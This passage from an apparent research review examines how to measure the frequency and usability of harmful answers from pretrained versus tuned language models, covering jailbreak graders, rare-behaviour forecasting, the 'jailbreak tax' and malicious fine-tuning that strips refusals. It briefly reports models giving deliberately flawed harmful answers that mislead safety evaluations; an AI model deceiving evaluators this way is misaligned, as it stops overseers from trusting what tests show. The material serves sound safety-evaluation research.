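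An evaluator who assumes that a helpful-only model never refuses will overestimate how often it gives harmful answers. Mistaking its refusals for ignorance is a more serious error. If a helpful-only model refuses a fifth of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge and the evaluator marks the refusals as wrong answers, the model will look less capable than it is.

### Frequency at the scale of a deployment

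A test might use 1,000 requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. If a model gives a harmful reply to one request in a million, the test will almost certainly find none, but a service that handles a million such requests a day will produce about one daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from small tests. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a request, which is the chance that a single random reply to it shows the behavior in question. A request that fails every time in a test of ten replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

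1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a model receives 100,000 requests and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. In practice the probabilities are very uneven, and a few requests account for much of the risk. Evaluators have to predict the highest probabilities in a set of requests much larger than the test set.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

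As an invented example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the line continues, the exponent will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 should then get a harmful reply about 1.7 percent of the time, 170 times the highest probability in the test.

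They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and underestimated it 34 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a hundred, but not to show whether tuning doubled or halved a model's rate.

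The choice of behavior to measure is a bigger problem when comparing pretrained and tuned models. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the harmful information, because that can be calculated without sampling any replies. A pretrained model spreads its probability over many more wordings than a tuned one, so it may give the same information as often and still score lower. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided this by sampling replies and searching them for a keyword, but a reply can contain the keyword and be useless. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also assume that requests in deployment resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the old ones fail.

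Angell and colleagues address the narrower problem of measuring a very small elicitation probability without drawing tens of thousands of replies. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more readily, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, they count that reply as one hundredth of a reply. With this correction, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

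*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026 by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), takes another route to rare events. Instead of extending a line past the data, the method searches its way into the tail and keeps track of how rare each stage is. One of its tests measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt. The researchers sent 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They varied those prompts, accepting only variations that stayed above the threshold, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of the new replies started at 1,719 tokens, and after another round at 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of these shares:

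0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 queries. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have turned up about one such reply, too few for a reliable estimate.

This method needs only the model's replies, and its estimates rest entirely on observed cases. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers rather than questions a person would ask, and the method has been tested on excessive length and repetition, not dangerous help. Generating the prompts with a different model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how common a behavior is in real use. Applying the method to misuse would require a realistic distribution of requests and a graded score for how useful each reply is. The thresholds could then be raised from vague answers to usable ones,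 which would give the frequency that matters most here.

### Users who ask again

So far, each request has received one reply. A determined user can send the same request many times, and if each reply is usable with probability p, the chance of at least one usable reply in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a model's answers are usable, 300 draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one usable answer. At 10 percent, 29 draws are enough, and at 80 percent, two are. A patient user can therefore get a usable answer from a pretrained model as reliably as from a tuned one, even if the pretrained model rarely gives one. This can be inexpensive for someone running the model on their own computer, where nobody will notice the same dangerous question being asked 300 times.

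If an evaluator draws 300 replies and finds none usable, the same formula implies that the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a user who drew another 300 would probably get a usable one.

The p in the formula applies to a single request, so an average over many requests can mislead. A 1 percent average might mean that every request gets a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, or that one request in 100 always gets one and the rest never do. In the second case, 300 draws on a typical request would produce no harmful answers. Real models fall between these extremes. In the test by Angell and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave no harmful reply to 73 percent of the requests in 10,000 draws. Evaluators should therefore publish the rate for each request as well as the average.

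Drawing many replies from a model helps only someone who can recognize a usable one. Suppose that 300 draws from a pretrained model yield three usable answers, 57 that look like answers but contain serious mistakes, and 240 refusals or pieces of off-topic text. Anyone can discard the 240, and a person who knows the subject or can easily test the remaining answers may find one of the three. Someone who has to pick at random from those 60 has a 5 percent chance of choosing a usable answer, and drawing another 300 replies would not improve those odds. If 80 percent of a tuned model's answers are usable, the same person has an 80 percent chance of getting a usable one on the first try.

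## Grading how usable a harmful answer is

Counting usable answers requires a way to tell them from answers that only look usable. Many evaluations lack one and count every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Most of the evidence on how misleading this is comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Researchers rate a jailbreak by its "attack success rate", the share of harmful requests for which it gets a reply that a grader counts as harmful.

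*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models with 50 harmful requests and graded the replies in three ways. One family of methods succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent when graded by a trained classifier, and 2.7 percent when graded by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. It ranked first of the eight under the first two graders and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, 31 only restated the request. Pretrained models often restate a plain request too, so a search for refusal phrases would badly overstate the danger from them.

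The gap also appeared without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B 100 times. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, but the language model judge flagged a harmful answer for only half of the requests. An informal manual review put the share at about 42 percent. Some of the other replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

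### How StrongREJECT scores a reply

The language model judge in that study followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4, and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. StrongREJECT has a language model read the request and the reply, decide whether the reply is a refusal, and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings are then rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1:

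score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the request were for help with a rubbing bicycle brake, the answer "adjust the cable" might be rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.75 and give a score of 0.5. A complete guide with the top rating on both scales would score 1. A refusal scores 0, as does nonsense with the lowest rating on both scales.

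To test the formula, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models, and took the median rating as the truth. One of the models was Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training, so the set included some harmful answers of high quality. The bias in this table is the grader's average score minus the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Grader | Bias | Average size of error |
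|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 |

StrongREJECT was better at identifying harmless replies than at grading the rest. It gave an average score of 0.039 to replies that people had rated as completely harmless. On replies that people had rated above zero, its average error was 0.196, about a fifth of the scale. Comparing the severity of two models' harmful answers requires accuracy on these replies.

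The average score over all requests also mixes frequency with usability. In the invented split of 1,000 requests, a pretrained model gave 52 usable and 168 unusable harmful replies, and a chat model gave 80 and 20. If each usable reply scores 0.8, each unusable one 0.2 and everything else 0, the pretrained model averages 0.075 over all 1,000 requests and the chat model 0.068, which makes them look about equally dangerous. Averaging over harmful replies alone measures conditional severity, and gives 0.34 for the pretrained model and 0.68 for the chat model. The averages over all requests already include the refusals, so multiplying them by the frequency of harmful replies would count the refusals twice.

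### Convincing answers that are wrong

Neither of StrongREJECT's two ratings requires the answer to be correct. This matters for the multiplier claim because tuned models can be fluent and wrong. If tuning makes a model's harmful answers more polished but no more accurate, the "convincing" rating will still rise, and the tuned model will look more dangerous than it is. A pretrained model that gives the right steps in clumsy prose will lose points for the prose. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) argued that evaluators should focus on harmful output that is factually correct or that someone could act on, because many apparent successes were hallucinations.

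*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. Such replies are well suited to testing whether a grader can detect those errors. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 of them and ran several graders on them, all using the same language model. StrongREJECT rated 95.5 percent of the replies as successful jailbreaks. A simpler prompt that only asked for a verdict rated 57.8 percent as successful, and adding a web search lowered this only to 57.1 percent.

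Wu and colleagues' own grader, SEAV, passed 42.2 percent of the 154 replies. It splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, works out which steps must come before others, and checks whether the reply has them in a workable order. Then it scores how far someone could get by following the procedure. The pass rate is still high for answers that are supposed to be wrong, and it fell to 18.2 percent with a different underlying model and search engine. However, nobody checked each reply for errors, so some of those that SEAV passed may have been correct.

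Checking the order of steps made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues took 137 how-to guides from wikiHow and moved steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. Among the guides each grader had originally passed, StrongREJECT's verdict changed on 1.5 percent and SEAV's on 61.0 percent. When they rearranged the steps in a way that still worked, SEAV's verdict changed on 9.6 percent. The simple prompt's verdict changed on 71.9 percent of the broken orders but also on 26.6 percent of the working ones, so part of its sensitivity was inconsistency.

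### Graders with an answer key

Another way to check content is to decide in advance what a full answer would contain. *GuidedBench* (2025) gives each request a list of scoring points, and the grader checks whether the reply contains them instead of judging how harmful it is. A modest language model can do this, and according to Wu and colleagues, the method cut the variation between graders by at least 76 percent. But every scoring point has the same weight, so a reply that leaves out one of a procedure's 12 points gets 92 percent even if the procedure doesn't work without it.

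*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference differently. Its grader checks, in order, whether the model refused, then whether the reply is on topic, detailed enough and correct. The first check a reply fails determines whether it is labelled rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect, and a reply that passes all four is labelled successful. These labels fit the four groups used for counting frequency, with "unhelpful" and "incorrect" combined into the group of harmful but unusable replies.

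Liu and colleagues tested the grader on 200 harmful requests with four models and five jailbreaks. Five graduate students also graded the replies and settled disagreements by majority vote. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and jailbreak, the success rates were:

| Grader | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.0% |
| HarmBench | 35.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
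| Liu and colleagues' grader without the reference | 18.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' grader with the reference | 9.7% |
| Graduate students | 11.1% |

Removing the reference nearly doubled the rate. HarmBench reported about three times the human rate and StrongREJECT about twice, which is more troubling because both had almost no bias in the 2024 test. The students may have applied a stricter standard than the earlier raters, and the replies came from different models and jailbreaks. A grader that agrees with one group of people on one set of replies can still be far off when the raters and replies change.

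The reference answer is a weak point. Liu and colleagues wrote it with help from GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. If the reference and a reply share an error, the grader will miss it, and a correct answer that takes a different route may fail. Many of the failed replies were labelled "unhelpful" and few "incorrect". That could mean vagueness is a more common problem than error, or that grading against a reference of this quality misses many errors.

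Wu and colleagues ran SEAV, a stricter grader, on multi-step replies that four public benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 replies (51.0 percent) in one benchmark, 17 of 49 (34.7 percent) in another, 15 of 68 (22.1 percent) in a third and none of 77 in the fourth. These are disagreements rather than proven mistakes, since nobody independently settled which verdicts were right. But the range suggests that the rejection rate depends heavily on how carefully each benchmark's replies were labeled.

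On 262 replies that people had labeled as successful or not, SEAV agreed with the labels 91.6 percent of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0 percent. The extra checks therefore did not improve agreement with human labels on ordinary replies, though a plausible wrong answer can fool people too. The checks are also expensive, at about $200 per 1,000 replies.

SEAV sometimes passed vague instructions, such as "tighten until secure", that are true but leave out what the reader needs to know. In a follow-up audit, 85.7 percent of the deliberately flawed replies had enough specific detail, compared with 44.6 percent of the relevant replies in the human-labeled set. A grader that rewards detail may therefore favor flawed replies.

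### When the judge treats two models differently

Two models can get different scores because the grader makes different mistakes on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that measured different things or measured the same thing badly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels, drawing on 6,642 labeled replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy cases. The human labels also measured whether a model complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work.

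The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the replies. On requests without a jailbreak, HarmBench was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A pretrained model's writing probably differs more from such judges' training data than either of these models' replies do.

An evaluator can correct for a judge's false positives by measuring its precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, separately for each model. Suppose a judge flags 100 replies from a pretrained model and 100 from a tuned one. If its precision is 40 percent on the first and 80 percent on the second, then 40 and 80 of the flagged replies are really harmful. This doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed, so someone also has to read a sample of the replies it didn't flag.

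Using several judges helps less than one might expect. For some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Judges can also agree by chance. If two judges each call 95 percent of replies harmless at random, they will agree 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 92 percent would be barely better than chance. The usual correction divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here that gives 1.5/9.5, or 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures and finds judges less reliable on subjective criteria and subtler harm categories.

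Style also affects judges' scores. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Rewriting an answer in a fearful tone, with the same information, lowered its score by 0.44 to 1.95 points, depending on the judge. Adding errors to the reasoning lowered the score by 4.5 points with Qwen3-8B as the judge but only 1.1 with Llama 2 7B. The judges rated quality rather than harm, but a judge that barely penalizes faulty reasoning is unlikely to detect that a harmful procedure wouldn't work.

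### Harmless questions with known answers

It is possible to measure how good an answer is without judging dangerous text at all, if a harmless question can stand in for the harmful one. For *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, either by instruction or by further training. In one variant they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous. They then used eight known types of jailbreak to get answers and checked these against the key. The loss of accuracy is the "jailbreak tax":

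tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't enter into it.

The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, reached 92 percent in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, and a tax of that size would reduce this to about 8 percent. Other methods, including retraining the model to answer, reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak got an answer had no clear link to how good the answers were. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose existing safety training made it refuse most of the reworded problems, lost up to 26 percent of its accuracy.

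Souly and colleagues had already found signs of the same effect. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without one, and found that the jailbreaks that worked best on safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

On this evidence, an evaluator might have treated the failures of a safety-trained model as mostly low in quality. Anthropic's Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7 percent. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 and 7.1. The table shows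 accuracy before the jailbreaks and the average after them:

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biology related to weapons (WMDP) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

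Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the last row. On the other four sets, it lost an average of 3.5 percent. With the strongest jailbreak in the study, it lost 2 percent across all five sets.

Multiple-choice tests understate how much a model loses, because guessing earns points. WMDP has four choices per question, so a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent. Haiku 4.5 lost 33 percent of its total WMDP score, but 47 percent of its score above that level. By the same measure, Opus 4.6 lost only about 3 percent.

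Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models when they compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues' newer results for Claude models contradict this. The two studies used different jailbreaks and questions, and Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined user might. The Llama models also all date from 2024, so they differ less in ability than their sizes suggest.

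Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 biology tasks that required it to use tools over many turns. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40 percent, compared with 8 to 15 percent on the single-question tests. The larger drop is consistent with small losses at each step adding up, as they do in long answers. However, the model followed some of the jailbreaks' instructions only part of the time, and a more careful attacker might lose less performance.

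### How good a safety-trained model's failures are

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. On all five sets of questions in their study, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was more accurate after the average jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 4.5 was without one. So even if jailbreaks rarely succeed on a strong model, the answers they produce can be more useful than a weaker model's routine answers.

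The jailbreak tax also applies only when someone uses a jailbreak. A safety-trained model sometimes answers a plain harmful request by chance, and the prompt then contains nothing that would make the answer worse. A helpful-only model needs no jailbreak, so an evaluator who estimates the severity of its harmful answers from a safety-trained model's jailbroken replies will tend to underestimate it.

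There is some evidence that failures can be less severe than a model's general ability suggests. Many of the replies Llama 2 gave when repeated requests got past its refusals were useless, and some newer models deliberately put errors into their harmful answers. Both effects vary between models, and the deliberate errors vary even within one model family, so an evaluator has to grade each model's failures rather than assume the same reduction in severity for all of them. For the strongest models, safety training appears to protect mainly by making harmful answers rare, since there is little sign that those answers are of poor quality.

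### A protocol for grading two models

The following procedure would give a fair comparison of a pretrained model and a tuned one:

1. Send both models the same requests, and draw the same number of replies to each.
2. Before anyone reads the replies, have experts list what a working answer to each request needs, and mark the points without which it would fail.
3. Count refusals and off-topic text separately, as when measuring frequency, and leave both out of the usability score.
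4. Hide which model wrote each reply and shuffle the replies together. Tone and layout can still give a tuned model away, so reduce each reply to a plain list of its steps in their original words.
5. Have at least two experts, working separately, mark each point as correct, wrong or missing, and check that the order works. Report their agreement with a correction for chance.
6. Count a reply as usable if a reader with a stated level of skill could act on it without supplying any of the essential points.
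7. Use an automatic judge for the remaining replies only after comparing it with the experts on both models, including replies that it didn't flag.

Step 4 may change a reply's meaning. When Wu and colleagues used SEAV to reduce 322 replies to lists of steps, an automatic check found that 91.0 percent kept their meaning. The experts should therefore be able to consult the original when a list looks odd.

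Safety-trained models may also refuse so often that too few replies are left to grade. Souly and colleagues calculate the worst-case margin of error for an average score, at 90 percent confidence, as 1.64 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of graded replies. For 313 replies, the margin is 0.05. If a model refuses 99 percent of 1,000 requests, only ten replies remain, and the margin grows to 0.26, about a quarter of the scale. The evaluator would have to send many more requests to learn how severe that model's failures are.

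The two models' remaining replies will also answer different requests. A safety-trained model is more likely to answer the mild or ambiguous ones, while a pretrained model may answer requests from across the whole set. The two averages could then differ because of the requests rather than the quality of the answers. Evaluators should also compare the models on the requests that both answered, even though this leaves fewer replies.

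Expert answer keys for the most dangerous requests would themselves be dangerous. Souly and colleagues avoided this by choosing requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, but such requests test little of a model's rarer knowledge. As a reasonable compromise, evaluators can grade mostly answers about harmless procedures of similar length and difficulty, and have a small group of experts grade answers to a few hazardous requests under restricted access. If tuning improves the harmless answers much more than the hazardous ones, the harmless questions are a poor substitute, and evaluators will need to do more restricted grading.

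## What direct comparisons of pretrained and tuned models found

Few researchers have compared the harmful answers of a pretrained model with those of its tuned version, and none seem to have used both expert graders and matched conditions. The existing comparisons rely on automatic scores, and most change more than one thing between the two models. They still give a rough idea of the multiplier's size and what reduces it.

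### InstructGPT and toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues made an early comparison in 2022. They took 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence beginnings, and had GPT-3 and InstructGPT continue them. Each model did this with an instruction to be respectful, with no instruction, and with an instruction to be biased. An automatic service, the Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the continuations. The table gives average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The middle column is a version that had received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning:

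| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT's outputs were 16 percent less toxic than GPT-3's when the models were instructed to be respectful, about equally toxic without an instruction, and 40 percent more toxic when the models were instructed to be biased.

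InstructGPT gave its users more control. Switching from the respectful instruction to the biased one raised GPT-3's score by 0.052 and InstructGPT's by 0.204, about four times as much. Which model produces more toxic text therefore depends on who is using it. Suppose that a share x of users ask for biased text and the rest ask for respectful text. The average scores are then:

GPT-3: 0.233 + 0.052x

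InstructGPT: 0.196 + 0.204x

The two are equal when x is about 0.24, so InstructGPT would be the less toxic model overall if fewer than about a quarter of its users wanted biased text.

Supervised fine-tuning alone did not have this effect. The supervised model (middle column) responded to the instructions about as weakly as GPT-3 did, and it was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions. However, its continuations fit the openings worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate text. The effect also depended on model size. Under the biased instruction, InstructGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters (0.263 against 0.250) but about twice as high at 6 billion (0.512 against 0.261). A result from one stage of tuning or one size of model may not hold for another.

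Any large model has been trained on enough abuse to write more of it, so this test provides little evidence about requests where the model might lack the knowledge to answer.

### Harmful requests scored from 1 to 5

Wang and colleagues, who described the typical ways in which pretrained models fail to answer, also measured how harmful their answers were. They sent five pretrained models 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight areas such as fraud, malware and physical harm. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

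- relevance, meaning how well the reply obeyed the request
- clarity, meaning how concise it was
- factuality
- depth, meaning how much evidence it gave
- detail, meaning how technical it was

GPT-4 also explained its scores, and human reviewers approved 87.5 percent of the explanations.

The pretrained models received the requests in three ways: plainly, after a few simple worked examples, and after a few carefully written ones. For comparison, the researchers took the chat version of each model and trained its refusals away. These chat models received the requests plainly. The table shows the average of the five scores:

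| Model | Pretrained, plain request | Pretrained, simple examples | Pretrained, careful examples | Chat model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.05 | 3.75 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2.83 | 3.54 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.13 | 3.71 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.24 | 3.28 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM-7B | 2.59 | 3.42 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

With plain requests, the chat model scored higher in all five pairs, as the weak form of the multiplier claim predicts. But with the simple examples, the gap shrank by at least three-quarters in every pair, and with the careful examples, every pretrained model scored higher than its chat version.

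The comparison was uneven, though. The chat models were given no worked examples, which might have improved their answers too. After the developer's instruction tuning, they had also been briefly trained on harmful data to remove refusals, which may have made their answers worse.

The separate scores also only partly support the usual view that pretrained models wander off topic. For Baichuan2, the pretrained model scored 3.05 for relevance and the chat model scored 4.34. But the two versions of LLaMA2-7B scored almost the same, at 3.93 and 3.92, and at 70B the pretrained model scored higher, at 3.55 to the chat model's 3.14. The prompt marked where the question ended and the answer began, which probably helped the pretrained models stay on topic. The larger chat models may also have kept some of their refusals after the retraining. For LLaMA2, the chat models' advantage came from the other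 four scores, especially clarity and depth.

### Why the average score misleads

Wang and colleagues also tried the worked examples that Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had written to make pretrained models behave like good assistants. With these examples, LLaMA2-70B hardly ever did what the request asked, and its relevance was only 1.22. Yet its average was 3.29, higher than its 3.13 for plain requests. The average alone would misleadingly suggest that the examples made the model more dangerous.

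Scores of 4.99 for clarity and 4.99 for factuality raised its average. A short refusal is concise and contains no false statements, so it can score nearly full marks on both without helping a malicious user. LLaMA2-13B showed the same pattern, averaging 3.29 despite a relevance score of 1.32.

Treating relevance as a condition for harm avoids this, for example by rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying relevance by the average of the other four. LLaMA2-70B then gets 0.04 with the assistant-style examples and 0.32 with plain requests, which is the right order. LLaMA2-7B gets 0.34 for the pretrained model with plain requests, 0.53 for the chat model and 0.70 for the pretrained model with careful examples. These figures are rough because I calculated them from average scores. A proper calculation would multiply the scores for each reply before averaging.

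Even the corrected score mixes frequency with severity, as any average over all requests does.

### How the scale changes the multiplier

Dividing one such score by another doesn't give a reliable multiplier, because the scale starts at 1, so a reply with no depth at all still gets 1 point. Pretrained LLaMA2-7B scored 2.01 for depth and the chat model scored 3.38, a ratio of 1.7. Subtracting that point from both scores gives 1.01 and 2.38, a ratio of 2.4, which is 40 percent higher for the same replies.

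The table shows the effect on all five scores for LLaMA2-7B:

| Quality | Pretrained, plain request | Chat model without refusals | Ratio on the raw scale | Ratio when the scale starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.93 | 3.92 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 3.38 | 4.83 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Factuality | 3.75 | 4.65 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Depth | 2.01 | 3.38 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Detail | 2.18 | 2.85 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
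| Average | 3.05 | 3.93 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A ratio of scores equals a ratio of harms only if a score of zero means no harm and each additional point adds the same amount of harm. Starting the scale at zero meets the first condition but not the second. If harm rose with the square of depth, the multiplier for depth would be 5.6 instead of 2.4. Nobody has measured how harm rises with any of these scores.

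Moving the zero point can't change which model has the higher average, but changing how scores map to harm can. Suppose half of one model's replies score 1 and half score 5, while every reply from another model scores 3. Both average 3, but if a reply needs at least a 4 to be usable, half of the first model's replies are usable and none of the second's are. Evaluators should therefore publish how many replies got each score. An evaluator who has decided in advance what counts as usable can then calculate the ratio of usable replies, which does have a clear meaning.

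StrongREJECT rescales its ratings to start at zero, so it avoids the first problem. It still has the second, since a reply that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4.

### Comparisons after malicious modification

Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful 21 such models became after nine kinds of modification, most of them malicious. For nearly every combination of model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent.

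The set included pretrained and tuned versions of the same models. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores after the malicious modifications, as graded by a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT's judgments:

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
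| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The tuned version was more harmful at every size of Llama-3 and less harmful at every size of Qwen3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the pattern was the same but some of the gaps were smaller. For example, the tuned version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.76 and the pretrained version scored 0.84. All the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defenses scored between 0.82 and 0.85, so any multiplier at that size was small.

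StrongREJECT's separate ratings offer a partial explanation. The two versions of Llama-3 8B refused equally often after modification, but the tuned version's answers were slightly more specific (4.82 compared with 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 5). At 1B, the gap in specificity was larger (4.71 compared with 4.33), and the tuned model also refused less often. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the benefits of Llama's instruction tuning survived the modification. Tuned Qwen3 4B, however, kept more of its refusals (15 percent, compared with 9 percent for the pretrained version) and gave less specific answers when it complied.

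Another possible reason is that the pretrained Qwen models already behaved like assistants. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several unmodified models. Pretrained Qwen3 4B answered five requests and refused four. Pretrained Llama-3 1B answered none and continued the user's prompt in nine cases. If Alibaba put instruction data into Qwen3's pretraining, as it did with Qwen2, later tuning would have added less.

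These scores are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get from an unmodified model. Most of the malicious modifications were further training on harmful requests paired with answers, which is a kind of instruction tuning. After one of them, pretrained Llama-3 1B answered eight of ten requests. The comparison is therefore between two models that have both learned to follow harmful instructions, one of which had already been instruction-tuned. It does show that someone able to retrain a model can remove most of the gap between the pretrained and tuned versions, at least at 8 billion parameters.

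Mistral-7B allows a more direct comparison because its scores were reported before any modification. The pretrained version scored 0.31 and the tuned version 0.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the pretrained model's poor instruction following. They read ten of its replies and found five direct answers, one refusal and four incoherent replies. The tuned model gave nine answers and one incoherent reply.

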